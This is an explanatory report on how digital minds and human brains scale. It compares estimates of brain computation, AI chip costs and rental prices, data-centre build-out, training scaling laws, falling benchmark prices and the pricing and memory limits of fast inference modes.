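# How digital minds and biological brains scale: cost, speed and memory compared

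## What it means to add capacity to a mind

Thinking and remembering take physical resources. In people and other animals these are brain cells, the connections between them and food. In a computer they are chips, memory and electricity. The study of how minds scale is about how adding these resources affects thought, and what it costs. In this report, "digital minds" are the AI models now in use and whole brain emulations, and the term implies nothing about consciousness. A whole brain emulation is a so far hypothetical computer simulation of a particular scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. For biological brains, the report covers cognitive enhancement, which is any intervention meant to make a living brain think or remember better.

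Several writers on the future of AI expect it to be much easier to add capacity to digital minds than to brains, because people can buy more hardware but not a second cortex. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. Sotala (2012) had already made much the same case in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. The claim has several parts, and some could be true even if others are false.

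### How a mind gains capacity

The simplest way to enlarge a mind is to give it more parts, such as neurons in a brain or processors in a data centre. Sotala cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But size is not the only factor, since sperm whales have brains about five times the size of ours.

Faster parts let a mind do the same thinking in less time. Sotala estimates that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

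More minds can also work side by side, whether they are hired colleagues or copies of a program, and what that buys depends heavily on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on this subject, takes the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Computer scientists have a formula for the general problem, Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds. If a fraction f of a job splits among n processors and the rest does not, the job speeds up by a factor of

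1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 95% of a task can be divided among processors, a thousand processors finish it about twenty times faster than one would, and a million are barely faster than a thousand. Sotala notes that the extra processors can still take on a larger problem in the same time.

Human institutions may show a similar pattern. PhilGoetz, a commenter on the reading-group guide, counted significant advances in science and technology from four different lists and found that output per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. PhilGoetz blamed poor organisation, but others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Nobody in the exchange had data to distinguish between the two explanations, so the figure is weak evidence about what a million well-coordinated copies would achieve.

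Better design also adds capacity, because better methods let a mind do more with the same hardware. The gains can be very large. In one example, which Sotala quotes from a 2010 report by US presidential advisers, performance on a production-planning benchmark improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

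A mind can also gain memory, either internally or in an external store. An external store is any record the mind consults instead of remembering, such as a notebook or a search engine.

### Five questions for any method

A genetic test, a brain implant and a rack of chips have little in common as objects. Five questions make them comparable:

1. What does the method cost to develop? Development cost is whatever someone must spend once before the method works at all.
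2. What does the next unit cost, once the method works? The unit may be a chip, a copy, an implant or an enhanced person.
3. How long is the lag between paying for added capacity and being able to use it?
4. Where is the ceiling, the point at which the method can add no more, and what constraint sets it?
5. What gain in thinking or remembering has anyone actually measured?

Raising a child is the oldest way of adding a mind to the world. Evolution has already produced the design, so none has to be developed. In the United States, raising a child costs an average of $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, according to 2010 figures that Sotala quotes. Gestation takes nine months, and it is then close to two or even three decades before the new person does productive work. Food, medicine and similar resources limit how many people there can be. Each child adds one ordinary human mind, which starts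 out knowing nothing of what its parents learned.

The unit cost of a digital mind is hard to define because it is not obvious what counts as one mind. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one cluster of chips might provide conversation for a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller would count a hundred minds, since that is how many the users meet, while someone paying for the electricity would count one cluster. A cost per mind therefore means little unless it specifies whether it refers to each virtual friend or to the whole cluster.

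### The brain as a physical system

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells specialised for sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many other cells. A neuron collects incoming signals on branching fibres called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down its output fibre, the axon, to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and changes in these weights are a large part of how brains learn. Most estimates put the number of synapses between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, according to Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

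Neurons signal slowly by electronic standards. Bostrom gives a peak firing rate of about 200 times a second (200 Hz) and a top signal speed of 120 metres per second along the axon. The 200 Hz figure is approximate, and researchers have recorded some cells in slices of human cortex firing at more than 300 Hz. The average rate is far lower. Carlsmith estimates 0.1 to 1 spike per second for each neuron, mostly because spikes use energy and the whole brain runs on about 20 watts. Carlsmith relies partly on a 2003 calculation by Lennie, which found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body does.

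Energy limits the size of a brain as well as its activity. Bostrom names skull volume and metabolic demands as the most obvious limits on the number of neurons, and adds cooling, development time and signal delay. Cooling becomes harder as a brain grows, because doubling its dimensions gives it eight times as much tissue producing heat but only four times as much surface to lose it through.

The limit on human brain size is usually explained by the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that a different limit is reached first. A pregnant woman must feed two brains, and he claims her gut could not supply enough nutrients if they were any bigger. Dettmers cites no study for this, and it would take one to decide between the two explanations.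 Both limits come from pregnancy and birth, so neither applies to a digital mind.

### What digital hardware escapes

Bostrom argues that a digital mind is free of all these constraints. *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages, five of hardware and five of software. A microprocessor running at 2 GHz is ten million times faster than a neuron at 200 Hz, and its signals can travel at the speed of light. Engineers can keep adding processors up to very high physical limits. They can also add memory, both long-term memory and the small working memory in which people hold four or five items at once. Electronic parts are also more reliable than neurons and do not tire after a few hours' work.

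Programmers can edit a digital mind, duplicate it, and give all the duplicates the same goal. Copies can share what they have learned by swapping files. A digital mind could also have built-in machinery for engineering or programming, like the machinery people have for vision, which does an immense amount of processing without any feeling of effort.

Sotala sorts similar material into advantages of hardware, self-improvement and co-operation, and adds a fourth heading for human handicaps such as faulty heuristics and socially motivated thinking. Both accept that an emulated brain would have fewer of these advantages than an AI designed from scratch. Bostrom doubts that first-generation emulations could exchange memories directly, because they would not store memories in a common format. Sotala notes that emulations might be hard to modify if nobody yet understood the brain, and might co-operate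 no better than people do now.

Most of the list is qualitative, but one item includes figures that anyone can check. Bostrom says that if a signal must travel between any two parts of a mind and back in less than 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds leaves 5 milliseconds each way. At 120 metres per second a signal covers 0.6 metres in that time, so every part must fit inside a sphere 0.6 metres across:

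volume = (π/6) × 0.6³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres.

For the electronic system it is easier to work backwards. A sphere of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres is about 1,050 kilometres across, and a signal that crosses it in 5 milliseconds moves at 2.1 × 10⁸ metres per second. That is 70% of the speed of light, or roughly what light manages in optical fibre. At the full speed of light, which is the speed Bostrom quotes, the sphere would be 1,500 kilometres across, with a volume of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres. The ratio between the brain and the machine is the ratio of the two signal speeds, cubed:

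(2.1 × 10⁸ / 120)³ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸.

Bostrom's "eighteen orders of magnitude" is right but less impressive than it sounds. The 0.11 cubic metres allowed at the top signal speed would hold more than seventy human brains, so energy and birth must limit the size of our heads long before signal delay in the fastest fibres does. Delay matters more for slower fibres, because the allowed volume scales with the cube of signal speed. At 12 metres per second, it drops to about a tenth of a litre, less than a tenth of one brain.

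A more serious qualification is that the example assumes the machine responds only at human speed. A 2 GHz processor completes a cycle every half a nanosecond, in which time light travels 15 centimetres. A neuron at its peak rate fires once every 5 milliseconds, in which time a fast axon carries a signal 60 centimetres. A signal therefore travels less far per processor cycle than per neuron firing. A digital mind could be as big as a dwarf planet and respond about as quickly as a person, or it could be small and run enormously faster, but it could not be both that big and that fast, at least for thinking that draws on all its parts at every step.

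Dettmers makes a related point about machines of ordinary size. As transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheaper, but moving data to where it is needed improves much more slowly. A manufacturer could put a huge number of arithmetic units on one chip, but no memory could keep them supplied with data. Commenting on an internet forum as tim_dettmers, he also argued that a cluster has a maximum size, beyond which adding machines reduces its processing power because networks scale so badly. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) presents the opposing argument of Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level chip software. Fu argues that present chips are vastly underused and that designing software and hardware together more effectively will bring another tenfold gain. The two sides disagree about how soon digital hardware will reach its limits, but neither attributes those limits to a physical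 enclosure like the skull.

### How much computing would match a brain

A planet-sized computer matters only if a mind needs more than a roomful of chips but no more than people could build. The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can.

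The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives most weight, adds up the computation needed to model what brain cells do. Assuming 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second at each, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arrival takes one operation, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per arrival to cover complications and learning, which raises the upper end to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires takes a similar amount, from 10¹³ FLOP/s for very simple neuron models to 10¹⁷ for detailed ones. Carlsmith expects the brain's other signals, such as hormone-like molecules that drift between cells, to add little because they are mostly slower or rarer, or act on whole groups of cells. The overall estimate is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

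The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could match the retina with 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled that up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this approach less, partly because the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for every irreversible step of computation, such as erasing a bit. Anders Sandberg, whom Carlsmith cites, divided the brain's 20 watts by that minimum and calculated that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² such steps per second. One FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, so the limit in FLOP/s is lower.

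The communication method estimates the brain's computing power by comparing traffic across the brain's connections with traffic inside computers of known power. It gives roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith describes the method but did not vet it.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal degrees of confidence. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and Carlsmith says the choice of experts may have biased the result towards low numbers.

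Later estimates are mostly close to Carlsmith's or higher. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from his figure and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because brains are so efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit and notes that the question has no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸. This range is higher largely because the calculation assumes that neurons fire as fast as their recovery time permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which would take more energy than any brain could get.

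Dettmers is the real outlier. In 2015 Dettmers put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP/s and called even that a lower bound. The reasoning was that dendrites produce spikes of their own, so that a single neuron behaves like a small layered network. The sum multiplies 86 billion neurons by 200 steps per second, then by 10,000 synapses over five moments in time, then by 250 dendritic branches over another five moments:

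8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 10²¹.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in 2021 that the multiplication makes no sense. It counts an interaction between each branch of the neuron and every synapse, although most synapses are on other branches. A sensible program would combine the signals on each branch and then combine the branches, so the operations for the two steps would be added rather than multiplied. It would also keep a running summary of the neuron's state instead of comparing every recent moment with every other. Most synapses are also silent at any given time. These corrections cut the total by a factor of about 50,000. Byrnes declined to treat the remainder as an estimate and deferred to Carlsmith on how much computation is needed.

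Byrnes has the stronger case on the arithmetic. Dettmers could still answer that the sum leaves out a great deal, including gene regulation, protein signalling and the brain's non-neuronal cells, and nobody can yet prove that these take little computation to model. A deeper problem is that the computation needed to simulate a brain's mechanisms does not set a minimum for every machine that does a brain's work. Carlsmith compares the exercise to looking at an old bridge to judge whether you have enough bricks for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a good engineer might need fewer. Dettmers's later claim, in the forum comments, that human-level AI is "physically impossible with classical computers" depends on treating the figure as a minimum.

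A computer that meets Carlsmith's estimate would still need the right software to think like a person. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, some 400 times Carlsmith's central figure, but no one had such a program for it. The computer would also need enough memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, the computer lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

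Developers create machine learning software by training it, which takes far more computation than using it. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's notes uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, while training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

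## Buying more chips

The most direct way to enlarge a digital mind is to run it on more hardware. Technology companies have spent enormous sums doing this since 2023, and their spending is good evidence of what extra hardware costs and what it achieves. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Its rated speed is 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on eight-bit numbers, about twice Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain.

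### What a chip costs and how long it takes to arrive

Since 2023, the chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI added up the rated performance of all the chips of 24 kinds sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance here means a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on, so gaining speed by calculating less precisely does not raise it.

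Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49% figure is an average of these uneven gains.

Cheaper computing also explains only a small part of the build-out, which came mostly from higher spending. Based on Epoch AI's figures, total quarterly spending on these chips rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the performance a dollar bought rose about 2.5-fold.

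The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The estimates come from financial reports and company disclosures, and they include chips that have been sold but are not yet running.

The largest known data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. It has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at their rated speed. For most sites, Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and public statements to estimate how much electricity the site can draw, then works out how many chips that would run. The figure for Colossus 2 is more reliable than most because SpaceXAI disclosed the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI thinks its estimates for record-holding sites have an 80% chance of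 being within a factor of 1.3 of the truth.

A data center that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build on average. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing to the date when the site can draw that much power. The dates are approximate because clouds can hide sites from satellites and permits appear irregularly. Build times also vary widely. They ranged from 1 to 3.6 years in an earlier set of sites Epoch AI studied, though the shortest time was the builder's own projection for Colossus 2.

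Amazon built a 1.1-gigawatt site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. When Epoch AI listed it as the largest data center, it had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion. That comes to $50,000 per H100 of computing power, nearly twice the $26,000 that buyers paid for an H100 in 2025. The rest pays for buildings, cooling, networking and power equipment.

### An hour of computing and an hour of work

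Renting avoids the two-year wait, provided that somebody has chips to spare. In mid-October 2026 one index of actual transactions put the rent of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). An H100 supplies 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an hour costs

$2.74 / 1.98 ≈ $1.38 or $3.53 / 1.98 ≈ $1.78.

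If an hour of skilled human work costs, say, $60, the same money would rent 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 34 to 43 hours.

The comparison understates the chip's cost, because programs rarely reach its rated speed. A program that needs 16-bit numbers runs at about half the 8-bit rate, which doubles the price. If it also reaches only a third of the chip's rated speed, because the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, the price triples again to between $8 and $11 an hour, still far below the person's $60. Uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain matters more. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, the rent at full rated speed would be $138 to $178 an hour, more than the person costs.

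Rents do not always fall, either. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the hourly rent for an H100 falling from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.82 in January 2026. By February, chips available on demand had sold out. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found H100 rents rose 35% during 2026 and even the six-year-old A100 became more expensive. That is hard to reconcile with a transaction price of $2.74 in October. The trackers cover different sellers and contracts, and they seem to differ even on whether rents are rising or falling.

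The price per chip also depends on the size of the order. Rental contracts for two of Nvidia's newest chips became 10% cheaper in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. But Musk said prices were rising for large blocks with fast networking and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips. A buyer who wants one very large mind may therefore pay more per chip than a buyer who wants many small ones.

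An hour of computing at a brain's estimated speed is still not equivalent to an hour of human thought, because models running on the same kind of chip can differ greatly in ability depending on their software. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers.

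FLOP/s also leaves out the movement of data, which is Dettmers's concern. Epoch AI built a separate index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. FLOP/s alone would therefore have understated the growth of digital minds that year by nearly half.

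AI work can be expensive even when an hour of computing is cheap. Fortune (2026) reports that companies already pay more for AI than they used to pay for the human labour it was meant to assist. That is a sweeping claim, but it has a plausible explanation. The research firm Gartner warns that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so a company's bill can rise even if the price of running a model falls by 90%.

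### What more computing buys

Developers can spend extra computing on training a model or on running it for longer. In training, the standard measure of progress is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, whose charts CoRecursive, a software podcast, reproduces, found that loss falls as a power of the computing used. In symbols, with C for computing and a and b for constants fitted to experiments,

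loss = a × C⁻ᵇ.

Suppose b is 0.05. Ten times as much computing then reduces the loss by 11%, because 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ is about 0.89. Each further 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. If the first run cost $100 million, the runs that achieved the next two reductions would cost $1 billion and $10 billion at constant prices. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

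Developers have nevertheless kept paying. Computing for the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and its cost 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Computing for pretraining, the first stage of training, did stop growing for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken 10²⁷ operations and tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had also found ways to improve models with less computing.

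The shortage was a matter of timing. Colossus 2 could do 10²⁷ operations in about four days at its full rated speed, or in about 16 days at a quarter of that speed.

Letting models reason for longer before answering was one of the cheaper ways to improve their abilities, but its returns also diminish. Benchmark scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the computing used for inference until they approach the maximum, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of computing. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and since then the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year.

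Epoch AI found one exception to this acceleration, a programming test called WeirdML V2, on which progress continued at its old pace. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress did not speed up because recent training has not focused on working under such constraints. If so, part of the gain since 2024 depends on letting models use more computation as they work.

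### The falling price of a given score

Someone who needs a fixed level of ability faces a much better trend than someone who wants the best model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the price of the whole test. They then fitted an equation for each benchmark:

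log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time.

The middle term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures how fast the price of a given score changes. The fit includes only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model. Among these, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Many companies can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and further price falls should reflect better technology. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which they estimate lowers costs by 30% each year, to find the contribution of better algorithms. The last column below shows the fall for all models divided by the fall for open-weight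 models.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | Due to hardware | Due to algorithms | Remainder, perhaps competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× | 1.4× | 3.2× | 1.2× |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× | 1.4× | 3.3× | 2.5× |

The factors in each row multiply to the total, apart from rounding. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware figure of 49% a year would still leave algorithms contributing a factor of about three. The estimate is more sensitive to which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that set a new record for price or score, the yearly fall in price on GPQA-Diamond shrank to a factor of 1.2, less than hardware alone should have delivered. They suspect that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software,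 they had only 13 data points, too few to rule out a complete lack of progress.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI has reported prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI tracked the price per token at equal performance, whereas Gundlach and colleagues priced the whole test. A reasoning model may have a low price per token but use many tokens, so the price of the whole test is the better guide for comparison with human labour.

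Users have spent these savings on better answers. The cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose over the period, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Running SWE-bench Verified on some of these models costs thousands of dollars.

### From computing to useful work

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, is the best public record of what the company's pretraining has achieved. It gives the log-perplexity, a form of loss, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. This modest-looking improvement in prediction accompanied a very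 large change in what the models could do.

OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. So a buyer can forecast roughly how much a larger training run will reduce a model's loss, but cannot tell from that forecast what the model will be able to do.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation organisation METR. They found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A power law does not predict this acceleration from steady growth in computing. If computing grows by the same multiple every year, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the absolute drops gradually shrink.

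OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated methods and unused computing at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration is a measurement artefact. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but grants that the sample of test data was small. If gw is right, most of the acceleration is catching up, and it doesn't show that a dollar of pretraining now buys seven times as much as before.

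Loss also misses much of what improves a model. thezvi notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the same general point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while publishing Anthropic's own falling loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

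Paid work is a more direct test of usefulness. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched or beat a human professional's work on 2.5% of them. That result predates all the models released in 2026, so it is a baseline and not a measure of what agents can do now.

In a newer test, in November 2026, Epoch AI's staff tried six leading models on tasks from their own jobs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard they expect of an employee, even though the six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap between benchmark scores and real work is general. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026 show that the length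 of real tasks its models can reliably complete grew, but much more slowly than popular forecasts implied.

### Electricity, factories and money

A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to peak demand in the state of New York, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chips become more efficient with each generation, but companies install them faster than efficiency improves, so total demand keeps rising, and new chips can't run until there is enough power for them.

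The supply of chips depends on very few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Another factory takes several years to build and costs tens of billions of dollars, Fortune reports, and manufacturers hesitate because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed. A renter can add capacity quickly, but a company building a large site needs about two years, and the industry as a whole needs longer.

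AI developers used to calculate with 32-bit numbers and now commonly use 8 or 4 bits, which lets each chip do several times as many operations per second. This source of gains is nearly exhausted, because there is little or no room to use fewer bits.

Local governments can also block new sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI and its partners are building a Stargate data centre, has banned any further data centres. According to the same analysis, financing and equipment are likely to be difficult at this scale.

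Money may be the first limit on buying more chips. Anthropic alone spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year and says that building even faster would require dramatic economic changes. Even the present pace would be hard to sustain. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, selling 2.5 times as much computing each year requires spending to grow by a factor of 2.5 / 1.49, or about 1.7, annually. Four years of that would raise $1 trillion to about $8 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of what the American economy now produces. Investors were already uneasy in 2026, when shares in data-centre companies with heavy debts fell sharply. Unless AI earns enough to pay for hardware on that scale, or chips start improving much faster, purchases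 will have to grow more slowly.

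## Running a model faster

Companies that run large AI models now offer the same model at several prices, and the more expensive options return equally good answers sooner. Engineers distinguish throughput, which is how much a system processes per second, from latency, which is how long one item takes from start to finish. Adding chips mainly raises throughput, while a customer who pays for a fast mode gets lower latency.

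### What the fast services charge

A language model writes one token at a time. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that wrote up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). The fast version ran on chips from Cerebras, whose processors are the size of a dinner plate. In February, a smaller OpenAI model had passed 1,000 tokens a second on the same hardware (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark*, 2026). The cloud company Gimlet is aiming for up to 3,000 with Cerebras chips (Lagonsin, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, 2026).

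A fast mode can run without special chips. GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips at up to eight times standard speed, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI adds $500(!) Pro subscription, nerfs its existing $200 tier* gives the top speed in OpenAI's own apps as 300 tokens a second.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists higher prices for faster output from GPT-6.2 Astra. A million output tokens cost $20 in a batch job, $24 for an answer within eight hours and $28 for one within two. The standard price is $40, Fast mode costs $80 and Ultrafast costs $120. The Ultrafast price will rise to $240 in March 2027.

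A faster model also writes more tokens in an hour, so its price per hour is multiplied by both the speed-up and the ratio of the fast price per token to the standard one. The table compares several fast modes with the standard version of the same model.

| Fast mode | Speed, up to | Price per token | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5× | 6× | 15× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.5× | 2× | 5× |
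| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | 8× | 6× | 48× |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, until March 2027 | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× |
| GPT-6.2 Astra Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 4.5× | 6× | 27× |

The 4.5× figure comes from TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra e Sol arrivano su ChatGPT e Codex* (2026), which attributes it to OpenAI. In every row except the first, the hourly price is roughly the square of the speed-up.

These prices may not follow costs closely, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* describes the first Claude fast mode, which charged six times the standard rate. By May, fast mode on a newer model charged twice the standard rate, according to the user guide claudefa.st, for the same advertised 2.5-fold speed-up. Better engineering may explain some of the drop, but scarce capacity or profit probably explains much of the original price.

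The speeds are also the sellers' own maximums. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, written for Cerebras, Er (2026) says the service is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Opus 4.8 in fast mode. This comparison probably overstates Cerebras's lead, because it uses Cerebras's own best case ("up to 750") but takes the rivals' speeds from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

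An hour of GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast at 300 tokens a second produces 1.08 million tokens, or 810,000 words, and costs $324 for the output alone. An hour at standard speed costs about $7. The fast version therefore costs more per hour than the previous section's skilled worker, at $60 an hour, but it produces far more text than a worker could write in that time.

A programmer using Claude can type a command to get the next response at a higher speed. Anthropic says that if fast capacity runs out, the software returns to standard speed until more is available.

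### Why memory sets the pace

A chip keeps a model's weights in memory and must bring them to the processor to do any arithmetic with them. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. Many models use only some of their weights, the active ones, for any given token. If nobody has found a way to produce several tokens per reading, one user's speed has a simple upper limit:

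tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of active weights.

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. Take a model with 40 billion active weights, or parameters, stored at one byte each, on a chip with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second:

8 × 10¹² / (40 × 10⁹) = 200 tokens per second.

A chip with faster arithmetic would not help this user at all, because its processor would spend even more of its time waiting.

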